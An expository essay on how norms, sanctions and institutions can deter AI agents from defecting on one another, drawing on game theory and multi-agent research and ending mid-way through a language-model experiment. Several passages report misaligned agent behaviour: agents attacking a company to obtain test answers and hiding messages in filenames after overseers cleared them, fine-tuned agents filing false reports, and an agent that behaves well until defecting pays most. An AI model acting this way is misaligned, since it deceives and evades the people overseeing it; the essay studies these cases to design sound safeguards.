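# Norms and institutions that deter AI agents from defecting on one another

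## Defection, norms and the arithmetic of deterrence

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They place orders, write code, negotiate and spend money for whoever runs them. When agents with different owners share a resource such as a market or a code base, each may do better by breaking a rule that serves them all. Economists and computer scientists studied this problem in people and much simpler software long before language models existed, and their work supplied the basic terms and calculations.

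Harré (2025) points out in *From Firms to Computation* that trading was one of the first fields in which AI agents became key decision-makers inside firms. Suppose that several firms each run an agent that trades the same share, and that the exchange requires agents to honour the offers they post. An agent that posts large offers to sell and withdraws them a moment later can push the price down, buy cheaply and leave the others trading on a false price. If every agent does this, nobody can rely on a quote and all the firms lose.

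The agent that withdraws its offers is *defecting*, which means breaking a cooperative rule or agreement for its own gain or goal, at a cost to others. The agents are in a *social dilemma* because each gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate. Some defection is welcome. If the firms' agents had settled into quoting customers uniformly bad prices, the first agent to undercut the rest would also be defecting, but customers would benefit. *Unsafe defection* means defection that harms the other agents, their owners or outsiders, and does not include breaking a harmful agreement like that one.

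A *norm* is a shared rule of behaviour, and an agent that breaks it can expect disapproval or punishment from others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe norms as soft constraints, meaning that agents are not forced to comply but usually do because it is usually in their interest. An *institution* is a standing arrangement of rules, roles and procedures that applies norms, such as a court, a regulator or, in the example, the exchange with its rulebook and surveillance staff. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines institutions by their function, which is to monitor, enforce and maintain norms, and says that institutions may themselves be agents.

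The exchange can respond to false offers with a *sanction*, a penalty imposed on the agent after the violation, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or removal from the market. Sanctions achieve *deterrence* when they are likely or severe enough that an agent should expect to lose more than it gains by violating the rule. The exchange can also use *prevention*, which makes the violation impossible, for example by changing its software so that nobody can withdraw an offer for the first few seconds. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call the first approach enforcement and the second regimentation. The two are easy to confuse. Harré counts the position limits and circuit breakers of trading firms as graduated sanctions, but a limit that works by blocking the order is closer to prevention. Prevention works regardless of what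 the agent values, but somebody has to know in advance which actions to block, and the block also stops any honest uses of those actions.

### Rules from a designer and rules from interaction

Designers set some norms before the agents meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, call such a rule a social law. Their example is a Stanford project that aimed to fill a planned building with about 100 mobile robots, with department members each programming their own. No single programmer could plan every path, and robots that negotiated every encounter would have time for little else. But if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

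Shoham and Tennenholtz then prove what traffic laws can achieve for robots on a square grid. Their crudest law makes every robot travel through all the squares in one fixed order. The robots never collide, even if they cannot sense each other, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot might need nearly 10,000 moves to reach an adjacent square. A better law, which requires robots that can detect others one square away, sets up one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. The robots can then plan near-optimal routes. Both guarantees hold only "provided that all programmers abide by the law".

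The theory of social laws had assumed that agents would obey them, which is harmless within one department but much less so among rival firms. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, acknowledges this assumption and notes that some laws may be irrational to obey when each agent has a different designer. He calls a law stable if, among other conditions, no agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the other agent keeps it. Some encounters have a stable law that leaves agents a choice of permitted actions, even though no law dictating a single action to each agent would be stable. Other encounters have no stable law.

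Norms can also arise without a designer, from the way agents treat one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of file-sharing networks. Users may start by refusing files to people who share none, and the service may later make this norm part of an institution by building it into software that slows down anyone who contributes nothing. Until then, the users do all the enforcing themselves. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares such sanctioning to crowd-sourced punishment, since the agent that punishes a violator need not be the one the violation harmed.

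### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of the temptation to defect is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment, neither knowing the other's choice, and receive these payoffs (A's first, then B's):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gains A exactly 1 in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. The only law that secures 2 for both agents is a ban on defection, and it fails Tennenholtz's test because either agent can get 3 by breaking it while the other obeys.

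Now let the agents meet again. After each round there is a chance d of another, and each agent follows a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect a total of

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

An agent that defects now gets 3 this round and 1 in every later round that takes place:

3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d).

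Cooperation does at least as well as defection when 2 ≥ 3(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. At d = 0.8, the agents can expect five rounds, and cooperating yields 10 against 7 for defecting. At d = 0.3, cooperating yields about 2.9 against 3.4, so the agent defects. The course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* derive the same threshold from the same payoffs, but treat d as an interest rate or as the player's impatience. If an agent is both impatient and unsure of another round, d is its discount factor multiplied by the probability of another round, so either factor alone can bring d below 1/2.

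Gentler retaliation deters defection only if the agents can expect a longer future together. If the wronged agent defects for three rounds and then forgives, the threshold rises to about 0.54, and with two rounds of punishment it is about 0.62. The best-known gentle rule is tit-for-tat, under which an agent copies its partner's last move. After defecting against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent gains by cooperating again only when d is at least 1/2, because it must accept a payoff of 0 for one round to restore cooperation. But the threat of retaliation may not be credible. If d = 0.8 and B has just defected once, following tit-for-tat makes the two agents take turns exploiting each other, and A can expect about 8.3. A can expect 10 by letting the defection go, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment that was supposed to deter B. Permanent retaliation as described above has the same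 weakness. B would go back to cooperating because A has not yet defected, so A can expect 10 by letting the defection go and only 7 by punishing it. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* fixes this by having both agents defect for ever once either has defected. Each then does best to defect because its partner always will, which makes the threat credible, but a single misread order can end cooperation for good.

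In theory, cooperation fails when both agents know which round is the last. They defect in that round because no later round can punish them, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that people nevertheless often seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation they develop is that each player suspects the other might not be quite rational, which makes a reputation worth keeping. Whether language models respond to repetition in a similar way has to be tested by experiment.

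### Fines and the economics of crime

An institution can change the payoffs directly by fining defectors. Suppose it detects a defector with probability q and imposes a fine F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 3 − qF on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting on a defector yields 1 − qF, compared with 0. In both cases, cooperating does at least as well as defecting when qF is at least 1. The fine must therefore be at least 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, 10 if it is one in ten, and 100 if it is one in a hundred.

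Permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only for an agent that expects its partner to cooperate. With a fine, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does once qF exceeds 1, even if the two never meet again. Harré works through a version in which the penalty grows with the agent's record. Each defection costs an extra λk, where k counts the agent's defections and λ sets the severity. The gain from defecting is again 1, so with λ at 0.6 the penalty deters when k is 2 but not when k is 1. Harré's model punishes every defection, however. If only one in ten were detected, λk would have to exceed 10 to deter.

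The reasoning is that of the economist Gary Becker. A person commits an offence, according to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, and Becker sees no need for a special theory of the criminal mind. If Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment, the expected utility is

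pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, U is the amount of money, and the expression becomes Y − pf. If defecting earns 3 and the honest alternative earns 2, the fine deters defection when 3 − pf < 2, which means pf must be greater than 1.

Becker concluded that if only the product pf matters, society can save on police and courts by making conviction very rare and punishment very harsh. His own essay gives reasons to doubt this. An offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and the estimates for American felonies that Becker cites mostly show that pattern. Judges and juries may also balk at convicting when the penalty is severe. Michael Mueller-Smith later found that long prison terms often turn inmates into career criminals, according to the University of Michigan Population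 Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015). Becker's formula has no term for this effect. With software agents, a simpler problem is that a fine of 1,000 means little to an agent whose account holds 50.

Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the total loss to society. Because detection and punishment cost money, that level normally leaves some offences undeterred. This approach is reasonable for parking violations but poorly suited to violations so harmful that even one is unacceptable, where the case for prevention is much stronger.

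### Why the folk theorem promises so little

The prisoner's dilemma is one instance of a general result called the folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it. Suppose the players can jointly produce an outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than the others could hold it down to. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game delivers that outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a more demanding version in which threats must also be credible, meaning that the players who are supposed to punish must prefer punishing to not punishing, typically because they would otherwise be punished themselves. This version always holds for two players, but with more players it needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

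The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. In the game above, mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium at every value of d, because neither agent gains by cooperating alone. Willis and colleagues note that, in general, repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* refers to the "perverse unimportance of repetition". Which equilibrium a group of agents reaches depends on what each expects of the others, which the theorem does not address.

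The threat of retaliation can also sustain lopsided arrangements. If A cooperates in every round while B repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects, A averages about 1.3 a round and B about 2.3. A is being exploited but still gets more than the 1 it would get from permanent mutual defection, so if both agents are patient enough, the threat of retaliation can keep A cooperating. The payoffs also leave out effects on anyone outside the game. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting, two sellers' agents can sustain a cartel at d ≥ 1/2 by retaliating when either offers customers a better price. Willis and colleagues note that selfish agents may also punish cooperators to stop them from succeeding. A group's ability to punish can therefore help it enforce bad norms as well as good ones.

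### What the calculation assumes about the agent

Both conditions hold only for an agent that values what the sanction takes away. Becker observed that the same prison term costs more to a person who could earn more outside, so a punishment that deters one offender may have little effect on another. An AI agent might have no use for money beyond its current task, or no stake in a reputation that belongs to its operator. The calculation does not apply to an agent that does not maximise payoffs.

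The agent must also expect to face the sanction. It decides using its own estimates of q and d, which can be far from the true values. It is not deterred by a fine it has never heard of, or by punishment in a future round it does not expect to take part in. The course notes *Game Theory* likewise emphasize that strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection work because players expect that the game may always continue. An agent that shuts down for good when its task is complete does not have this expectation, because it knows which round is its last.

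Finally, someone must be able to identify a defector and recognise it the next time. Willis and colleagues warn that a partner's shirking can be hard to detect, and that players have a reason to shirk whenever they can escape punishment. The Cooperative AI Foundation presents verifiable IDs for agents as one remedy, since other agents could then refuse to deal with those that have no ID or a bad history. Harré's escalating penalty also depends on identifying defectors, because it needs a count of each agent's past defections, which an agent could reset by returning under a new name.

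## How a misaligned agent is modelled

Calculations of fines and retaliation assume that an agent wants a high payoff and breaks a rule only when doing so raises its payoff. This makes proofs easy, because anyone who knows the payoffs can work out which penalties are large enough. But Nash equilibrium considers only one agent deviating at a time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. But any two players who switch together double their payoffs, and the others drop to 0.

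*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) describes how computer scientists who design networks traditionally divided agents into "good guys", who follow the protocol (the prescribed procedure), and "bad guys", who do all they can to wreck it. Computer scientists call an agent that may do anything at all *Byzantine*, after a puzzle about an army. A general orders the soldiers to attack or retreat, but some of the group, possibly including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the order.

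A group of three cannot cope with one traitor. A soldier may hear "attack" from the general while the other soldier reports that the general said "retreat", and the first soldier cannot tell which of them is lying. In a group of four, the three soldiers can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. If the general is loyal, each loyal soldier gets the true order from at least two of three sources. If the general is the traitor, the three loyal soldiers compare the same three messages and reach the same decision. In general, a group without cryptography needs more than three times as many members as traitors.

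This argument doesn't depend on what the traitor wants, so it holds for a saboteur, a crashed machine or an agent with a bizarre goal. But using it requires confidence that there are few traitors. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) object that no limit on the number of traitors is believable in a service where every participant could gain by shirking. They also point out that a system designed only for selfish participants may collapse if one is broken.

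### The BAR model

Aiyer and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in the BAR model, which stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when deviating would benefit them. Rational members deviate only for a net gain, and the designer knows their utility function, including what they value and what they give up by participating. Byzantine members may do anything. Some are broken, but others may be pursuing a utility function the designer does not know, such as one that places value on harming users, so a malicious agent can count as Byzantine even if it is perfectly rational.

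The team used the model to build a backup service whose members store one another's files. The intended users were 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations. The service keeps its guarantees without any altruists if at most (n − 2)/3 of its n members are Byzantine and all the others are rational. This allows 9 Byzantine members among the co-workers and 166 among the students. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, there is proof that it broke the promise. Silence is harder to punish, because an outsider cannot tell whether the accused failed to answer or the accuser is lying. The protocol therefore lets members refuse service to a partner that does not send an expected message, and impose extra work on one that is late.

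Some of the assumptions would be hard to meet in an open market of AI agents. The model assumes that a trusted authority controls who joins and ties each member to one identity, so nobody can join under several names. It also assumes that rational members do not collude, and counts any that do as Byzantine. If ten of the 30 co-workers agree to shirk together, they exceed the limit of nine Byzantine members and the guarantee no longer holds, even though all ten are ordinary selfish people.

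### Coalitions and members with unknown aims

Abraham and colleagues treat collusion and unpredictable behaviour as separate problems and assign each its own number. A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k members can gain by deviating together. Under their strict 2006 definition, the strategies fail this test if even one member of the coalition gains. They chose this definition because one player may control the rest, for instance by hijacking their machines. A company that runs many agents and collects all their profits would be in the same position.

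A set of strategies is *t-immune* if no group of up to t members can make the others worse off, whatever it does. Write σ for the recommended strategies, T for the group and τ for what its members do instead. Then every member i outside T must have

uᵢ(T plays τ, the rest play σ) ≥ uᵢ(everyone plays σ).

An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating, and *t-immune* if no group of up to t agents can make the others worse off by deviating. A *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever the t agents do. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) adds the condition that the coalition cannot gain even if the t agents help it and share their private information. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, so it is only guaranteed to withstand a single agent deviating for its own gain.

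Halpern uses the example of n agents at a bargaining table to show how much the two properties can differ. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Universal staying is k-resilient for every k, because the members of any coalition that left would get 1 instead of 2. But it is not even 1-immune. In a group of 100, one agent that leaves for no good reason reduces its own payoff from 2 to 1 and that of each of the other 99 from 2 to 0.

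Selfish agents may leave a deal merely because they suspect that another agent is misaligned and will leave whatever the payoffs. Suppose an agent that stays gets 2 if everyone else stays and nothing otherwise, while an agent that leaves always gets 1. If each of the others leaves with an independent probability of 1%, the expected payoff from staying in a group of n agents is 2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. This is about 1.83 with ten agents but slightly less than 1 with 70, so a selfish agent in the larger group leaves too. A heavier penalty for leaving would keep the selfish agents in the deal but would not deter an agent that does not respond to payoffs. The others would be safer under a rule that let them close the deal without whoever left.

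Unexpected preferences are common. Halpern cites studies of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where a selfish user would share nothing. Almost 70% of users did share nothing, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because the people running them enjoyed providing everyone's music. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a driverless car that always speeds because its owner wants to show the world that someone so rich doesn't care about fines. They call this a troll, and since it wants the sanction, a larger fine may encourage it. They also describe a robot guide dog that refuses an order to cross because a car is running the red light. The robot breaks a norm of obedience for a good reason, but a designer who classes every rule-breaker as Byzantine would treat it as no different from a saboteur.

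Robust equilibria often do not exist. According to *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory for cryptocurrencies, no protocol is (k,t)-robust if any member may crash and communication is necessary but lowers the sender's utility. Robustness requires that following the protocol be the best choice whatever the t members do. If one of them has crashed, sending it a message achieves nothing, so a selfish agent would do better not to send it.

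Robust equilibria are easier to find with a *mediator*, a third party that agents may let decide for them and that follows a rule announced in advance. A trusted mediator solves the army's problem, because the general can give the mediator the order and the mediator can tell everyone. Abraham and colleagues worked out how large a group must be before its members can replace any such mediator by exchanging messages. The required size depends on what else the members have, such as a punishment strategy, a threat that would leave everyone worse off than in the equilibrium even if up to k + t members refused to help carry it out.

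| What the members have | Size needed | With one selfish deviator and one arbitrary member |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Known utilities and a punishment strategy | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Broadcast messages (approximate) | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography (approximate) | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure (approximate) | n > k + t | 3 |

"Approximate" means that a deviator may still gain a very small amount. Below these sizes, only some games have a substitute for the mediator. The small group in the last row needs a public-key infrastructure, a system that certifies who owns each cryptographic key. Abraham and colleagues concede that this moves the trust from the mediator to the infrastructure. If a misaligned agent ran that infrastructure, the guarantee would fail.

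### Models that need less knowledge of the agents

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) represents a system as a set of states and the steps by which agents move between them, and a norm as a list of forbidden steps. The designer checks whether the norm still achieves its objective when only some of the agents obey it. The model has no payoffs, and the check is the same whether the other agents missed the message announcing the norm, saw an advantage in breaking it or are computer viruses.

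In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC at the same time, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The norm requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release it all on its next turn, and the objective is that every agent repeatedly gets what it needs. If either *a* or *b* ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and the other is stuck, so both must comply. That is not enough, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner and leave *b* without one. If *c* or *d* also complies, the norm achieves its objective.

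Ågotnes and colleagues also define *k-robustness*, based on how many agents can deviate before a norm fails. For the printer norm this number is zero, because *a* can defeat it alone, even though the norm would survive a violation by *d*. A simple count can therefore hide that some agents matter much more than others. The norm survives a violation by *d* only because a separate norm, which the example treats as unbreakable, stops agents from taking equipment they have no use for. If *d* could take the printer, *a* and *b* would both be stuck, and the norm would need all four agents to comply. Designers can use the method to find where to add such a barrier, but not to predict who will comply.

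*Mechanism design* means choosing the rules of an interaction so that agents pursuing their own aims produce a wanted outcome. Robust mechanism design keeps the payoffs but relaxes the common assumption that the designer knows what each agent believes about the others. In their 2005 work on robust mechanism design, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris looked for rules that succeed whatever those beliefs are. Suppose a bidder in an auction values an item at 10 and the winner pays its own bid. The bidder should bid just over 4 if it expects a rival to offer 4, and just over 8 if it expects 8, so the designer needs to know these expectations to predict the bids. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding 10 is best in both cases.

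A second-price auction relies on bidders who care only about what they win and pay. If a bidder values the item at 10 and an honest rival bids 4, the bidder gains 6. A rival who has no use for the item and only wants to hurt the winner can bid 9, which cuts the gain to 1. Truthful bidding remains the best reply, but in the terms of Abraham and colleagues it is not 1-immune, because a single rival can lower the bidder's payoff.

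### Which model fits a language model

A more basic difficulty, which Ye and Steinhardt (2026) raise in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, is that mechanism design often treats an agent's preferences as fixed, whereas training and prompts shape what a language model does, sometimes in ways nobody intended. For example, models fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can misbehave in unrelated tasks. If a designer inferred a model's preferences from its behaviour before that training, penalties based on them could be wrong afterwards.

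The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against drawing strong conclusions from how models play the prisoner's dilemma. Rewording the game without changing its payoffs can change a model's choice, the game probably appears in the model's training data, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The essay's description of language-model agents as not very strategic or goal-oriented relies on research from 2024 and is now outdated.

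In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents left one another messages in filenames and rebuilt this message board after OpenAI had cleared it. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. The agents pursued a goal with some persistence, but Anderson sees no need to suppose that they carried it from one setting to another, and he calls such misalignment context-dependent. The incident is weak evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring and was using models with reduced refusals. The agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

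A misaligned agent may act much like a payoff maximiser for part of a task, then much less like one after reading a message from another agent. The Byzantine model allows for this change because a Byzantine member may do anything at any time, but its guarantees hold only if there are at most t such members. Anderson warns that one feature of a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, and copies of one model may well react to it alike. In a group of 30 copies, the number of Byzantine members could go from zero to 30 during a single task. (k,t)-robustness therefore seems most useful when the agents come from different developers and see different information. A designer should not assume that t is small for a group of identical copies.

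### Stand-ins for a misaligned agent

Experimenters need misaligned agents to test their rules on, and usually have to make them. The simplest method is to tell a model to care only about its own payoff. The resulting agent resembles the selfish agent of game theory, but its behaviour shows how well the model acts out selfishness on request. If it cooperates, it may have seen that cooperating would increase its payoff, or it may have missed a chance to gain by defecting.

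One way to model a misaligned agent is to give it a hostile prompt. Ye and Steinhardt wrote three, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit one to use the violation-reporting system against competitors. Such prompts are a realistic model of an owner who deploys an agent to do harm. But the more a prompt explains the attack, the less the experiment can show about whether the agent would have found it by itself.

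Narrow fine-tuning can produce a misaligned agent without prompting it to misbehave. Ye and Steinhardt trained the model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on 20,000 examples of bad advice or insecure code, none of which concerned the marketing, chatbot and fishing simulations in which they then placed it. They also trained a comparison model on good advice and secure code, to rule out extra training alone as the cause of any difference. They told the fine-tuned agents to follow the norms, but these agents still filed false reports against competitors, so the idea had not come from the prompt. This makes narrow fine-tuning the best of these methods for studying misalignment that nobody asked for. However, misaligned agents made up half of each population, so the simulations did not model rare infiltrators.

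Other experimenters give a model a persona, such as a character who likes to provoke conflict. This resembles Aiyer and colleagues' example of a member that values harm. Such a persona is useful for testing whether a rule still works when an agent is openly hostile, but a character who enjoys quarrels has little reason to hide its hostility. A subtler agent might behave perfectly for months to gain access to something valuable.

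### The agent that complies until defection pays most

None of these methods reliably produces a capable agent that keeps every rule until breaking one is worth the most. But the selfish agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma behaves this way once the stakes vary. With a 0.8 chance of another round, permanent retaliation lowers a defector's future payoff by 4 on average. This is more than the 1 it gains by defecting in an ordinary round, so it cooperates. In a round with ten times as much at stake, it gains 10 by defecting and still expects to lose only 4, so it defects.

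Until the round in which it defects, a misaligned agent has the same record as an honest one. Reputation can even make matters worse if partners respond to a long clean record by trusting the agent with larger sums. An institution that catches one defector in ten would have to charge a fine of 60 to close the gap of 6, and no fine will work if the defection also disables the institution. Capping how much an agent can gain in a single round is more promising. If the gain never exceeds 4, the ordinary threat of retaliation is enough.

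Immunity holds against the waiting agent without any such calculation, because the definition covers every strategy the t members might follow, including obeying for a thousand rounds and then betraying. Experiments are a much weaker check. Those of Ye and Steinhardt mostly lasted 15 rounds, and each agent kept only the latest five in its context, which leaves little room for a long-term plan. A longer experiment would help only if the agent did not realise it was in an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends distinguishing agents that comply to avoid the consequences from agents that would comply regardless, but the two may behave identically when enforcement is reliable.

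If current models show no sign of a coherent goal that persists across contexts, that is evidence against an agent secretly waiting to act on one. Developers sometimes cite this to argue that their models are safe, but Anderson points out that it does not rule out many agents suddenly becoming misaligned, with goals that arise only in the situation they have just entered. He considers this less dangerous than a coordinated group of schemers, but thinks that AI companies underestimate it.

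## Punishment by peers, from Axelrod's norms game to language models

The fines in Becker's calculation come from an authority that somebody has to fund. Without one, agents that share a resource can enforce a norm only by punishing one another, which lowers the punisher's own payoff. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a small population to see whether a norm could survive under these conditions, and published the results as *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his two models from scratch and overturned the more hopeful of his two conclusions.

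### The norms game

In Axelrod's norms game, each of twenty agents gets one chance per round to defect. Defecting gains an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19. If nobody defects, everyone gets 0. If everyone defects, each agent gains 3 and loses 19, for a total of −16. Before choosing, an agent knows the probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given other agent will see it defect. An agent that sees a defection can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2.

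Two traits determine what an agent does. It defects whenever its *boldness* exceeds S, and its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Both start at random values. After four rounds, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with occasional mutations. The agents don't calculate which traits would score best, and a trait spreads only because its carriers score well.

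If all the agents punished every defection they saw, defecting would rarely be worthwhile. A defector would expect to lose 19 × 9 × S, or 171S, which is more than the 3 it gains unless S is below about 0.018. But the agents that punish do badly. In a population where everyone always defects and only one agent punishes, the punisher sees about half of the other 19 defections and loses 19 a round by punishing them, while each of its targets loses only 4.5. The punisher falls 14.5 further behind the others in every round, and selection soon removes it.

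Punishing is therefore itself a social dilemma. An agent that prevents one later defection by punishing loses 2 points and saves itself 1. It also saves 1 point for every other potential victim, at no loss to them. An agent that follows the norm but leaves punishing violators to others is a *second-order free rider*, and it always scores better than an equally compliant agent that punishes. As vengefulness dies out, boldness becomes advantageous again and the norm collapses. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three quite different states, but he concluded that collapse was the normal outcome. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this by running the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations.

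### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing agents that fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same probability S of noticing this, and can give up 2 points to take 9 from the agent that did nothing. If everyone is fully vengeful, an agent that lets a defector off saves the 2 points it would have spent on punishing, but loses 18 × 9 × S, or 162S, on average. It therefore loses less by punishing whenever S is above about 0.012. When S is 0.5, it loses 2 points by punishing and an average of 81 by not punishing. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs.

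Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they let the simulation continue, the norm usually collapsed. When a norm is well enforced, there is very little defection to punish. Selection depends on relative scores, so defectors have an advantage only if they outscore the rest. When everyone punishes, a defector gets 3 − 171S and each of the others gets −1 − 2S, so the defector scores higher only if S is below 4/169, or about 0.024. Hardly anybody sees the few defections that still occur, so others are unlikely to notice when an agent ignores one. Forgiving agents gain a small advantage and spread. In periods with no defections at all, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, and it can drift downwards by chance until defectors have an advantage again.

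Galan and Izquierdo concede that behaviour over a million generations may be irrelevant to societies whose circumstances keep changing. Their other changes to the model are harder to dismiss. In Axelrod's version an agent can gain 3 in a round by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. People who grumble at a colleague for being late to a meeting seldom grumble at those who didn't complain. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the losses from punishing non-punishers to a tenth, for both the punisher and the punished, the norm collapsed quickly. An agent that lets a defector off then loses only 16.2S, so punishing is worthwhile only when S is above 0.12, and no sensible agent defects when the chance of being seen is that high.

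Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm survived in almost every run. Agents defected more often and more visibly, so those who ignored defections continued to be punished. This result depends on Axelrod's assumption that a single trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing bystanders who let them off. If agents could do the first without the second, they would free-ride by leaving the punishment of bystanders to others.

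The drift is a concern for AI agents because a population in which violations are rare could become less willing to punish them without any visible change in behaviour. A misaligned agent that had waited for a valuable opportunity to defect would then go unpunished. Operators could stage occasional violations to check that the other agents still punish them.

### The same threat can uphold a useless rule

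A metanorm can sustain a bad rule as well as a good one. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in 1992 in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If the members of a group punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish, each member does best to obey and to punish, whatever the rule demands.

Suppose that each of Axelrod's 20 agents loses 5 points a round by following a rule that benefits nobody. If each of the others has an even chance of seeing a violation, an agent that breaks the rule saves 5 points but loses an average of 85.5 to punishment. An agent that ignores someone else's violation saves 2 points but loses an average of 81. All 20 agents therefore obey the rule and punish violations, although each would be better off without it. High compliance is therefore not evidence that a norm is worth having.

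### Experiments with people

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in experiments published in 2000 and 2002 that people will pay to punish free riders, and that this sustains cooperation. The usual test is the public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so contributing one costs the contributor a net 0.6 and gives the group a total of 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. After seeing the contributions, players can spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

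Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it. The second-order dilemma should have prevented this increase. Galan and Izquierdo point to research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers, which would give punishers something in return for the tokens they spend. An AI agent may not share that enjoyment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that players in some societies also punish high contributors, which destroys much of the benefit of punishment.

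In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds 92.9% had joined the group with them. Because participants had seen what happened in each group, their choice is better evidence for the value of sanctions than a vote taken in advance would be.

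### Language models choose an institution

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted that experiment for language models. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to that group's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, members then received another 20 tokens. They could keep each token, spend it to add 1 token to another member's earnings, or spend it to remove 3. Before any sanctions, an agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

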